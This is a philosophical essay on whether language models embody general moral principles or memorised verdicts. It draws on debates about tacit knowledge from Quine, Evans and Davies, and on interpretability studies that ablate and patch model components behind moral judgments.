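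David Chalmers gives mechanisms a larger role in *Propositional interpretability in AI* (2025). He argues that researchers should interpret both the behaviour and the mechanisms of AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting something to be the case. He sets the challenge of "thought logging", building a system that would record all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. He assesses probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning as ways to do this, along with philosophical theories of what gives an internal state its content.

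A successful thought log would be excellent evidence about a model's principle, but it would have to record more than concepts. A principle is a proposition, such as that harming someone as a means is wrong unless many lives are at stake, and a feature that is active in texts about harm does not express one. The log would also have to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model can represent a principle without accepting it. Finally, the log's designers would need a theory of content to decide what any internal state means, so they could not identify the principle from the mechanism alone.

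Most of the argument would hold even if language models had no beliefs. A counting mechanism would still fit both utilitarianism and a constraint with a threshold, and finding one mechanism would still not show that nothing else affects the answer. But the contrast between Clara and David would change, because they differ in what they *think* about their aversion, and a system without beliefs has no thoughts about its own signals. Two such systems could still differ in how their verdicts depend on the harm signal as the stakes, the type of wrong and the question vary, and researchers can test this by changing the signal directly.

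## When internal structure can decide between principles

Linguists face a similar problem with grammar. Two grammars can classify every sentence the same way, and philosophers have argued since about 1970 over what could make one of them the grammar that speakers use. One answer is that the grammars can still predict different causes for people's judgments. The same reasoning applies to moral verdicts, and it suggests how an experiment on a language model could distinguish a general principle from a collection of memorised answers.

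### Quine's challenge

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. One is old-fashioned and draws on Latin, and the other is a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen, but both count exactly the same strings of words as English sentences. The boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. In Quine's sense, a grammar guides speakers who know its rules and can state them. Both grammars also fit what native English speakers say, but neither guides them.

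Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers unconsciously use one set of rules, and that a linguist who finds a different set that generates the same sentences has found the wrong one. Quine did not dismiss this, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence for it. Speakers' opinions about which sentences are grammatical cannot help, because both grammars generate the same sentences. Asking speakers about the rules does not help either. If one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC, we could ask speakers which division is the real one, but we do not yet understand that question ourselves. Quine suggested looking at other dispositions, such as which transformations or inferences speakers accept.

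King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these criticisms, but argues that he did not.

The same three possibilities exist for moral principles. A system conforms to a principle if the principle merely fits its verdicts, and consults the principle if it guides those verdicts. Chomsky's intermediate case is closest to mirroring, so anyone who claims that a network mirrors a moral principle has to meet Quine's demand for evidence.

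### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave such an account in 1981, using an invented language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) examines his account in detail. The language has 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

Two theories give the right meaning for every sentence:

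- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- The word theory has 21 axioms. Twenty give the meanings of the names and predicates. The last says that a sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to the thing named.

Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the word theory if she has a separate state for each word, and these states cause her to understand the sentences. Her understanding of each sentence would then depend on two states, and each state would help her understand ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knew only the list theory would have 100 separate states, one for each sentence.

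The two theories therefore predict different patterns of learning and loss. If the speaker has a state for each word, she should understand "Fa" the first time she hears it, provided she has met "F" and "a" in other sentences. If she loses the state for "a", through forgetting or brain injury, she should lose all ten sentences containing "a" together. If she instead has a separate state for each of the 100 sentences, she must learn each sentence separately, and she can lose one without losing the others.

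Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would be decisive. Wright disagreed, because evidence about learning and loss would determine which account of the brain to accept. Researchers are better placed with a language model because they can remove a component themselves instead of waiting for a brain injury.

### A five per cent difference

Martin Davies developed Evans's proposal in a 1987 paper with the question "Can a five per cent difference matter?" in its title. The difference is between a theory with 21 axioms and one with 20. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains that we can drop the word theory's last axiom by building its content into the axioms for the predicates. Under the new axiom for "F", joining any name to "F" makes a sentence that is true if and only if the thing named is bald.

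Forgetting a name has the same effect under both theories, so Davies added evidence from how speakers revise what they take sentences to mean. Suppose a speaker discovers that "Fa" says that John *used to be* bald. If she has one state for joining names to predicates, she may revise that state and then take all 100 sentences to be about the past. If each predicate has its own way of joining with names, revising the one for "F" will change only the ten sentences that contain "F".

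Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, summarises the resulting account. A person tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate internal element for each proposition in it, and these elements cause her explicit beliefs in a pattern that matches the theory's logical structure. If she gives up one belief that depends on a tacit proposition, she should also give up the others that depend on it, and if she changes one, the others should change correspondingly.

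### Twenty moral verdicts

Suppose a model judges five kinds of act, each done for one of four kinds of reason. It gives each of the 20 combinations a score, which is positive for "acceptable" and negative for "wrong". In a language model, the score could measure how much more probable the model makes the word "acceptable" than the word "wrong". The numbers in this example are invented.

| | For fun (1) | To spare someone's feelings (3) | To prevent an injury (7) | To save a life (9) |
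|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying (2) | −1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Breaking a promise (4) | −3 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Stealing (6) | −5 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Injuring someone (8) | −7 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| Killing someone (10) | −9 | −7 | −3 | −1 |

Two quite different systems could produce this table. A list system stores the 20 scores and looks up the one it needs. A weight system stores only the nine weights in brackets, and calculates:

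score = (weight of the reason) − (weight of the act)

The scores themselves give us some reason to suspect that the model uses weights, because few sets of 20 arbitrary numbers would fit nine weights so closely. But language models learn from what people write, so a model could have memorised the verdicts of people who weigh acts against reasons. Its list would then have the same pattern.

The weight system mirrors the general principle that an act is acceptable if and only if the reason for it outweighs the act's seriousness. The list system has no general principle, because a principle has to cover untested cases. Suppose we teach both systems that blackmailing someone to spare another person's feelings scores −2. The weight system can give blackmail a weight of 5, and will then score it −4 if done for fun, 2 if done to prevent an injury and 4 if done to save a life. The list system gains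 one entry and has no score for the other three cases.

Ablation should also distinguish the systems:

| What researchers remove | Scores that change |
|---|---|
| One stored score | 1 |
| The weight of one act | 4, all in one row |
| The weight of one reason | 5, all in one column |
| The subtraction step | all 20 |

If researchers set the weight for stealing to zero, all four scores in its row rise by 6 and the other 16 stay the same. Only two of the four verdicts flip, because stealing to prevent an injury or save a life was already acceptable. Researchers who looked only at the verdicts would miss half of the changes.

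To run the test on a real model, researchers would write each of the 20 cases in many wordings, remove one component at a time, and record how much each score changed. They would also have to remove components in groups, because networks often have several parts that do the same job, and removing only one of them may change nothing.

A real model could also combine both systems. Philosophers since Kant have discussed lying to save a life, so a model might have memorised a verdict on that case even if it also has a general weight for lying. Removing the weight would then raise the other three scores by 2 and leave that case's score unchanged.

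Davies's five per cent difference has a moral counterpart too. The network could do the subtraction in one part for every kind of act, or in five separate parts, one for each kind. All 20 scores would be the same either way. Suppose further training makes the model stricter, so that a reason has to weigh twice as much as the act. If one part does the subtraction, changing it makes the model stricter about everything, but if five parts do, the model could become stricter about lying while its verdicts on killing stayed the same. In that case it would have had five standards that happened to agree rather than one standard for all acts, which seems a significant difference between moral outlooks.

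### Verdicts that fail together for another reason

Davies also described a case, retold in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, that could mislead anyone who relies on patterns of loss. A speaker has memorised the meanings of 100 sentences separately, but she stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the supply of a nutrient to one row fails, she loses the meanings of ten sentences that share a word, as if she had lost an axiom for that word.

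In a language model, an attention head could easily carry the word "stealing" from the middle of the prompt to the last token, where the model looks up one of 20 stored scores. Removing this head would disturb all four verdicts about stealing, even though the model has no weight for stealing. A change in all four verdicts is therefore only moderate evidence that a model has such a weight.

Davies's diagnosis is that the nutrients do not respond to the information in the cells. This is why revision is a better test than loss. Researchers could train the model on a single new score, for instance that stealing to spare someone's feelings scores 1 instead of −3. In a list system, the other 19 scores should stay the same. A weight system can reach the new score by lowering the weight of stealing from 6 to 2, which raises the other three scores in that row by 4. It can also raise the weight of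 sparing feelings from 3 to 7, which raises the other four scores in that column by 4, or combine the two changes. Training on one example often has side effects, so researchers should look for these specific patterns rather than for any change in the other scores.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* considers whether a trick like the nutrients could also defeat the revision test. For example, we could add a device to the list system that shifts the other scores in a row whenever one changes. But to shift each score by the right amount, the list and device together would have to contain the same information as the weights, spread over more parts. If the test then counted them as a weight system, that would not obviously be a mistake.

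### Peacocke's level 1.5

In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a level of description, which he called level 1.5, between the top two of Marr's three levels. It specifies what information an algorithm uses, but not the steps by which it uses that information.

The list system and the weight system compute the same function, so they are the same at Marr's top level. They differ at his middle level, but so do systems whose differences are unimportant. For example, one weight system might subtract the act's weight from the reason's, while another subtracts the reason's weight from the act's and reverses the sign. These are different algorithms, but they draw on the same nine weights, so they are the same at level 1.5. The list system draws on 20 separate scores, so it differs from both at that level.

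Level 1.5 seems the right place to look for a moral principle. Two people can follow the same principle even if one always thinks about the victim first and the other always starts with the benefits.

Wright's own proposal is similar. To explain how pigeons find their way home, he suggests, we would first write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly in, and then find out how actual pigeons embody it. He sees no general reason to expect a separate brain state for each item in the program. If he is right, a network could embody the nine weights without having nine separable components, so failing to find such components would not prove that the network lacks those weights. But Wright admits that philosophers urgently need to clarify what it means for a system to "embody" information.

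### Wright's doubts and what a shared cause stands for

Wright proposes this alternative because he finds several faults in Evans's account. One is that Evans ascribes only 20 states to the speaker, one for each word, although the word theory has 21 axioms. Evans defines these states so that anyone who has them already understands whole sentences. His account therefore has no role for the remaining axiom, which covers how words are joined, although the theory would be useless without it.

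Wright also finds the definitions circular, because they explain understanding a name in terms of understanding predicates, and vice versa. The weight system has a mild version of this problem. Its scores determine only the differences between the weights, so adding 3 to all nine weights would not change any score.

His most important objection is that learning and loss give no reason to prefer the word theory to a list theory that includes some extra causal claims. We could keep the 100 axioms and add that a single brain state helps cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a". This predicts the same losses without assuming that the state has anything to do with John. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that any theory required to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever else it mentions.

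Wright's objection identifies a limit on what ablation can establish, even if Miller is right about how to classify theories. If removing a component changes four verdicts about stealing, we know that the verdicts share a cause, but not whether the component represents the wrongness of stealing, the legal penalty for it, or how angry it makes people.

This limit matters most when two features always occur together in the tests. Harm as a means and personal force do so if researchers use only cases like Footbridge and Trolley. Suppose they find a component whose removal makes the model judge pushing someone more acceptable but doesn't change its judgments about flipping a switch. Further ablations on the same cases could not show which feature the component represents, because the internal structure would look the same either way. It would help to add the trapdoor case, which involves harm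 as a means without personal force, and the case of the bystander knocked off the footbridge, which involves personal force without harm as a means.

| What the component carries | Shove as a means | Trapdoor as a means | Bystander knocked aside | Switch, side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | changes | changes | no change | no change |
| Personal force | changes | no change | changes | no change |
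| Only the two combined | changes | no change | no change | no change |

Even these cases separate only the possibilities that someone has thought of, as Kripke's problem would lead us to expect.

Heal gives an example of how little a pattern of shared causes can establish. She imagines someone who predicts other people's heart rates by unconsciously experimenting on a spare heart inside her own body. If the spare heart's muscle weakened, a group of her predictions would change together while others stayed the same. This is the pattern Davies requires, so by his definition the person tacitly knows a theory of the heart. Heal accepts this conclusion, suggesting that nothing could carry more information about hearts than a heart.

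A language model might produce moral verdicts in a similar way. Training rewards it for predicting what people write, so it may contain a detailed model of how people react to lying and stealing, and base its verdicts on their likely reactions. An ablation study could then find a component for each of the nine weights, but these would be the weights that *people* give to acts and reasons. To test for this, researchers could describe to the model a community that approves of stealing, then ask it whether the members would condemn a theft and whether the theft is wrong. If a component affected both answers in the same way, it would probably represent people's reactions.

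### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. A version of his account from 1990 sets three constraints:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs and outputs that share a pattern in their meaning must also share a causal mechanism.
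- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share the pattern must have a physical property in common, which engages that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not meet the last constraint. These networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" produces a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so the patterns share no single property that could engage the same mechanism every time.

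Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. Language models represent words as vectors, and words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. She argues that this closeness is enough for the same mechanism to process similar inputs, even if they have no property exactly in common.

This concedes too much to Davies in one respect, because most language models give a token the same initial vector in every prompt, and the context changes it only later. But "stealing" and "taking without permission" share no tokens, so Budding does need a weaker constraint for inputs that share only their meaning. Similar vectors do not establish a shared mechanism. "Permissible" and "forbidden" occur in similar contexts and probably have similar vectors, but a moral principle has to treat them as opposites.

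Her stronger evidence comes from interventions. In 2022 Kevin Meng and others looked for stored facts in GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its activity so that it gave wrong answers, then restored the activity piece by piece until the right answer returned. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the model. They then changed the weights of one such layer to link the Eiffel Tower to a different city, such as Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and mostly did not affect unrelated facts.

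If GPT-J had memorised every sentence separately, changing one should not have affected its paraphrases. Budding concludes there is preliminary evidence of a common cause. She also thinks interventions answer Quine, because they can distinguish two systems that behave identically.

This is a good answer to Quine, but the evidence from GPT-J does not yet concern general principles. Whether a system is causally systematic depends on which pattern we ask about. GPT-J seems to have a shared mechanism for different ways of stating a single fact. A list system with 20 moral verdicts could have such a mechanism too. Changing its verdict on whether it is wrong to steal to spare someone's feelings could change its answer to every paraphrase of that question. To find a weight for stealing, researchers would have to show that the change also affects its verdicts on stealing for other reasons.

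Distributed representations also make the results harder to interpret. Budding notes that one unit often takes part in several unrelated processes, so an edit can have unintended effects. Information about a single fact may also be spread over several layers. She cites a 2023 study by Peter Hase and others, which found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places where the facts seemed to be stored.

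An ablation that changed more scores than expected would therefore not rule out weights. If the same neurons carried part of the weights for both stealing and lying, removing them would change eight scores instead of four. The researchers could then look for a direction in the hidden state that affected only the scores for stealing.

### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Evans did not think these states were ordinary beliefs. Wright repeats Evans's comparison with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn her family about it, take small doses to build up resistance, or feed it to an enemy. The rat only avoids it, so saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it avoids the food. A speaker's tacit knowledge of what "a" means is equally inflexible, because it only helps her speak and understand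 the language.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such tacit knowledge is not knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection to reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. Budding acknowledges this controversy but keeps the term for consistency with Davies and the AI literature. She focuses on what such states can explain about a model's behaviour, which does not depend on what they are called.

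But Evans's comparison suggests a further test of moral weights. A person's belief that stealing is wrong affects not only her verdicts but also what she advises a friend to do, whether she will help with a theft, and whether she thinks a thief should apologise. If removing a model's weight for stealing changed its verdicts but none of these other things, the weight would be more like the rat's aversion than like a belief. If its advice, plans and refusals all changed too, in ways that made sense given its other goals, the case for ascribing the principle to the model as a whole would be much stronger.

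## Locating the components that produce moral verdicts in language models

Researchers need to identify components to remove before they can run an ablation test like the one for the 20 invented verdicts. Since 2025, several groups have found parts of language models that respond to moral text or change moral answers, and have often called these parts moral. Whether that label is accurate depends on what the researchers compared them with.

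### Neurons labelled as moral

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) looked for neurons that respond differently to moral and immoral statements. They wrote pairs of statements on six themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. In one pair about care, the moral statement is that we should always help a stranger in distress, and the immoral one is that we may ignore him. They typically counted a neuron as "moral" if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of pairs and the difference in activity exceeded a small threshold.

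If there were 100 pairs, a neuron that responded at random would reach 55% about 18% of the time. Since models can have millions of neurons, many could pass by chance unless the threshold for the size of the difference excluded them.

Schacht and Lanquillon then set the activity of these neurons to zero. In some models, removing the neurons for care made the answers less empathetic, so these neurons influence what the model writes. But a less empathetic answer can still reach the same verdict. The main measure was a probe trained to tell moral text from neutral text, and it doesn't detect whether the text recommends pushing the man or leaving him alone. Some of the neurons for sanctity also responded to punctuation, and removing them sometimes made the text less coherent.

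The only controls were a smaller set of morally neutral statements, so a "moral" neuron could be responding to kindness, approval, or anything pleasant. Pairs of polite and rude remarks would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used Transluce, a platform on which a language model describes each neuron after seeing the texts that activate it most. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "harm", "duty" or "fair", and excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense.

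The model was given 54 prompts, of which 31 were versions of Trolley. Fifteen of these varied how the agent redirects the trolley, for example with a lever, a laser sensor or a bribe. The other 16 varied who the people are, for example five strangers on one track and the agent's sibling on the other.

About 5% of the neurons listed for each prompt were ethics-related. The most active of these typically ranked third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. Moral words in the model's answers could have produced this difference, because each neuron's score was its highest activation over both the prompt and the answer. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that life-and-death decisions themselves engage components involved in moral judgment. Chance also affects the rankings, since two prompts that differed only in spacing shared just six of their ten most active neurons.

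Dasdan and colleagues did not alter any activity inside the model. They also used no non-moral prompts for comparison, so we can't tell whether 5% is more than a prompt about, say, a recipe would produce. They acknowledge both limits and call the study exploratory.

The model's recorded verdicts are more relevant to which principle it follows. Although each of the 31 cases set one life against five, the model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. A consistent utilitarian would probably have been more decisive. But the model answered each prompt only once, and it may have learned to avoid choosing between groups of people.

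### Three things a "moral" component could respond to

As the first section explained, a head that changes a model's answer to a prompt ending "is morally" could be responding to moral content, to normative judgment of any kind, or just to the word "morally". Normative judgment includes verdicts on whether an act is rude or unwise as well as whether it is wrong. Liga and colleagues set out what each explanation predicts:

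| What the heads respond to | Effect on moral verdicts compared with verdicts by other norms | Effect of leaving out "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | larger | still larger for moral verdicts |
| Any normative judgment | the same | still the same for both |
| The word "morally" | the same | the heads matter little for either |

Testing these predictions takes prompts that differ in one respect at a time. Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs, which are two short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, so that one describes something better than the other:

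- Moral: comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground.
- Etiquette: greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party.
- Prudence: inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip.
- Evidence: verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it.
- Aesthetics: trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion.
- Descriptive: the harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

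The descriptive pairs are not about anyone's conduct. The moral pairs and the pairs about the four other norms use the same sentence patterns.

Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing what the study was about. They chose the better version in each pair, said whether the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics, evidence or none of these, and rated how moral the difference was from 0 to 3. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four of the five gave the intended answers and its moral rating was suitably high or low. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The moral pairs were rated 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

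Each phrase appeared in two prompts, one ending "is morally" and the other ending "is". Both prompts began with two sentences about something good (a sunny day) and something bad (a flat tyre), which made the models more likely to continue with an evaluative word. A model's score for a phrase was the total probability it gave to 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total for 14 negative words, such as "wrong". Its *preference* in a pair was the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

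The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions. Liga and colleagues wrote down their main hypotheses and how they would interpret each result before running any model on the new pairs.

### Measuring what a head contributes

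The measurement has five steps:

1. Run the model on the worse phrase, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and record the score.
2. Run it again, but replace one head's output with its output from the better phrase. The change in the score is the head's effect.
3. Repeat this for every head in the model. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 512.
4. Ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, and divide it by the sum of all the effects for that pair. The result is the head's *share*, and the shares for each pair add up to one.
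5. Add up the shares of the heads under study, average the total over the moral pairs and over the pairs about other norms, and divide the first average by the second.

If eᵢₕ is the effect of head h on pair i, the head's share for that pair is |eᵢₕ| ÷ Σ|eᵢₖ|, where the sum runs over every head k in the model. A ratio of 1 in the last step means the heads contribute equally to moral verdicts and to verdicts by other norms.

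Shares are necessary because some sets of pairs produce larger effects in nearly every head. In an earlier search, Liga and colleagues compared 73 moral pairs with 32 pairs about neutral topics such as the weather. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, so this criterion would classify most of the model's heads as moral. A pilot study in the same model instead compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that had the same ending and answer words, and the average effects were almost equal.

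For example, suppose a head has an effect of 0.06 on a moral pair and 0.03 on a pair about etiquette. If the effects of all the heads add up to 0.30 on the moral pair and 0.15 on the etiquette pair, the head's share is 20% in both, although comparing the raw effects would make it look twice as important for morality.

Shares ignore the sign of each effect, so a group of heads could have the same share for two kinds of verdict even if copying its output improved one and worsened the other. Removing the heads is a useful second test because it shows whether the preference shrinks or grows.

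Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads in each model whose effects differed most between moral and neutral pairs in the earlier search. They call these the *located heads*. Measuring them on the same pairs would exaggerate the difference, because a head can rank in the top ten partly by chance. All the main tests therefore used the 227 new pairs.

Using new pairs removes the effect of luck, but heads chosen on moral pairs may still slightly favour other moral pairs even if they do not respond to morality. This is because a model rarely uses its heads in exactly the same proportions for two sets of pairs. Liga and colleagues therefore also chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, and did the same with pairs about other norms. With the word "morally", the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and the heads chosen on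 other norms favoured those by 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Choosing heads on moral pairs therefore gave no special advantage.

### A circuit for many kinds of evaluation

The located heads contributed about equally to moral verdicts and to verdicts by other norms. The table gives the pooled ratio of shares for the 14 models, with 97.5% confidence intervals. It also gives the median percentage of the preference lost when the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average over all prompts.

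| Prompt ends with | Moral share ÷ share for other norms | Moral preference lost | Preference by other norms lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 23% | 28% |
| "is" | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) | 18% | 21% |

Liga and colleagues decided in advance that a ratio would show no meaningful preference if its whole interval lay between 0.8 and 1.25. Both intervals lie within that range. Without the word "morally", the heads contributed slightly *less* to moral verdicts.

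Individual models varied around these averages. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio ranged from 0.83 in base Llama-3.1-8B to 1.22 in base Qwen2.5-14B, and the interval lay wholly between 0.8 and 1.25 in only eight of the 14 models. The evidence that these heads are not specifically moral is therefore stronger for the group than for any single model.

When the prompt omitted the word "morally", the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten heads chosen at random, so they were not merely responding to that word either. They also mattered when the prompt ended "is socially", when it asked a plain question, and when it contained only the phrase and "is".

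Even "normative judgment" may be too narrow a description. The located heads had about a fifth more share on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs, but this may not mean that they respond more to judgments of conduct, because all the descriptive pairs were about things, such as a harvest. Liga and colleagues wrote further pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.09). With it, their share was about halfway between their shares on the pairs about things and the pairs about other norms. This result is more tentative because language models, rather than the five human raters, checked the new pairs.

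The researchers also tested the models on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments. Half are acceptable, such as "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people", and half are unacceptable, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Removing the located heads reduced the gap between the models' average scores for the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

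This is a large effect for ten heads, but the models still usually distinguished acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. With one prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. Other components must also contribute, and some could be specific to moral verdicts. The test shows that the ten heads matter for moral verdicts, but since every ETHICS scenario is moral, it doesn't show whether they matter more for moral verdicts than for other kinds.

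The heads also seem less important when the answer is not an evaluative word. In one test, the models had to choose between the two phrases, labeled A and B. In only six of the 14 models, removing the located heads weakened the preference for the morally better phrase more than removing any of 20 random sets of heads did. Some models may therefore use different components to choose an act than to call it right or wrong.

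### Features for a word, and a category the models recognise

Liga and colleagues got a different result with sparse autoencoders. They used 14 sets of learned features from seven of the models and picked out the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features were responding to the word "morally". Across the 14 sets, when "morally" came after a descriptive phrase, such as one about a good harvest, the features were 70 to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases dropped to between 1 and 33% of its previous level.

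Anyone who labelled these features by looking only at moral prompts would have called them moral. But the result doesn't show that the models lack moral features, because the autoencoders missed most of what changes between the two phrases in a pair. They may have missed features that respond to the difference between comforting a child and mocking one.

The models can recognise moral matters. The researchers asked them to complete prompts made of a phrase followed by "is a matter of". For 81 to 92% of the prompts, the models gave the highest probability, out of five standards, to the one the human raters had chosen. Random guessing would match the raters 20% of the time.

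A probe could also identify the standard from the output of the located heads with 83% accuracy. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so the information seems to be widely available in the network.

Liga and colleagues tested whether the information that a matter is moral affects a model's verdicts. Using a Jacobian lens, which approximates how the later layers turn a hidden state into words, they found a direction in the hidden state associated with words such as "morality" and "ethics". In seven of eight models, removing this direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard reduced the moral preference by 2 to 11%. Preferences based on other norms fell less or not at all. The models therefore seem to use the information that a matter is moral, but only a little.

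This effect might have come from the topics of the moral pairs rather than the moral standard. To check, the researchers wrote 23 sets of twins, in which the same carelessness endangers either someone else or only the agent. For example, one twin is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other is about not fastening your own. A probe trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. But removing the neurons that best separated moral pairs from the rest weakened the preference in both twins by about the same amount. Those neurons seem to respond more to the situation, such as a car and a seatbelt, than to whether it is a moral matter.

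### How patching can mislead

Patching results depend on what researchers copy and where they copy it from. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) patched whole layers to study the Knobe effect, the tendency to call a side effect more intentional when it is bad. They gave three models 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones, and asked them to rate how intentionally the agent had caused the outcome, from 0 to 10.

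Before fine-tuning, harmful side effects scored 0.06 to 0.51 points higher than beneficial ones. Afterward, the difference was 1.60 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.67 in Mistral-7B and 3.83 in Gemma-2-9B. In a small study of people, the difference was 3.15 points.

Raimondi and colleagues then ran each story through the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. They replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state after one layer with the original model's, and let the fine-tuned model finish. At the best layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that fine-tuning had placed the bias in a small set of middle-to-late layers.

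The comparison with the original models is a good control for the claim that fine-tuning introduced the bias, but the patch does not locate the bias this precisely. If the researchers replace the hidden state after layer 15 with the original model's, they undo everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 15 layers. The later the patch, the more closely the combined model resembles the original, which barely had the bias. The difference was therefore bound to shrink at some layer, even if fine-tuning had spread the causes of the bias evenly across layers. Replacing only what a single layer adds to the hidden state would be a better test.

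Raimondi and colleagues also used four general benchmarks to check whether patching damaged the models. Average performance changed by only about 1%, but individual scores changed more. In Mistral, the score on a test of truthful answers fell from 56% to 46%, while the score on a test of general knowledge rose from 53% to 59%. Both ended close to the original model's scores, 43% and 59%, so the patch seems to have reversed much of the fine-tuning, not only the moral bias. Asking the models whether someone intended a harmless act with no good or bad side effects would have tested whether other judgments of intention changed too.

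Patching a direction carries another risk. Aleksandar Makelov and others showed in 2023 that a patch can change the answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use for the task. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 if a death is a means and −1 if it is a side effect, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects the verdict, but it is 0 in every ordinary prompt of this kind. Neither coordinate explains how the model distinguishes means from side effects.

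Suppose researchers patch the direction halfway between the two coordinates, copying its value from the prompt about a means, (1, 0), into the prompt about a side effect, (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The verdict changes because the second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1. The patched direction combines the first coordinate, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the verdict, with the second, which affects the verdict but is 0 for both prompts. The researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that they have found the model's representation of harm as a means.

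Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that some good explanations also meet this definition of an illusion. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's group trained and tested its directions. The dispute is about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. A successful patch along a learned direction still needs other evidence, such as a demonstration that the direction predicts the model's answers when nobody intervenes.

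Liga and colleagues base their main causal claims on copying a head's whole output. In the example, copying both coordinates would leave the second at 0, so the verdict would not change. To check that their ratio did not depend on one way of measuring, they also copied in the opposite direction, changed the answer words, patched only the last token and tried other groups of heads. The pooled ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.12 with "morally" and between 0.86 and 1.03 without it.

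This problem is more likely to affect their results for the direction associated with moral words, because removing a direction can also create an unusual hidden state. They reduced one source of error by deriving the direction from the words for each category rather than from the pairs on which they tested it.

Removing whole heads can mislead too. In Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, replacing the output of any ten heads at every position could destroy the preference entirely. Because these models were so fragile, the located heads would have looked indispensable without the random sets for comparison.

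### What a shared circuit implies about moral principles

Liga and colleagues asked whether the components they found were specifically moral. Any conclusion about which moral principle the models follow goes beyond that question.

A circuit used for judgments about etiquette and prudence as well as morality is compatible with many moral principles. In a utilitarian model, other components could estimate total well-being and pass the result to the located heads. In a model with a constraint against killing as a means, they could pass on whether someone's death is a means. The heads might turn either input into a preference for "right" or "wrong" in the same way that they produce a preference for "rude" or "unwise".

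A shared circuit is not evidence for utilitarianism, even though rating everything as good or bad resembles measuring everything on a single scale. A constraint can affect the same rating, for example by giving killing as a means a very low score unless many lives are at stake. A separate moral circuit would not have been evidence for deontology either, since a utilitarian could also have one.

The pairs are not designed to separate these principles. Utilitarians and deontologists agree that comforting a crying child is better than mocking one. In a pair from the earlier search, nearly everyone also prefers lying to save innocent lives over lying to save your public image, although the strictest deontologists would forbid both.

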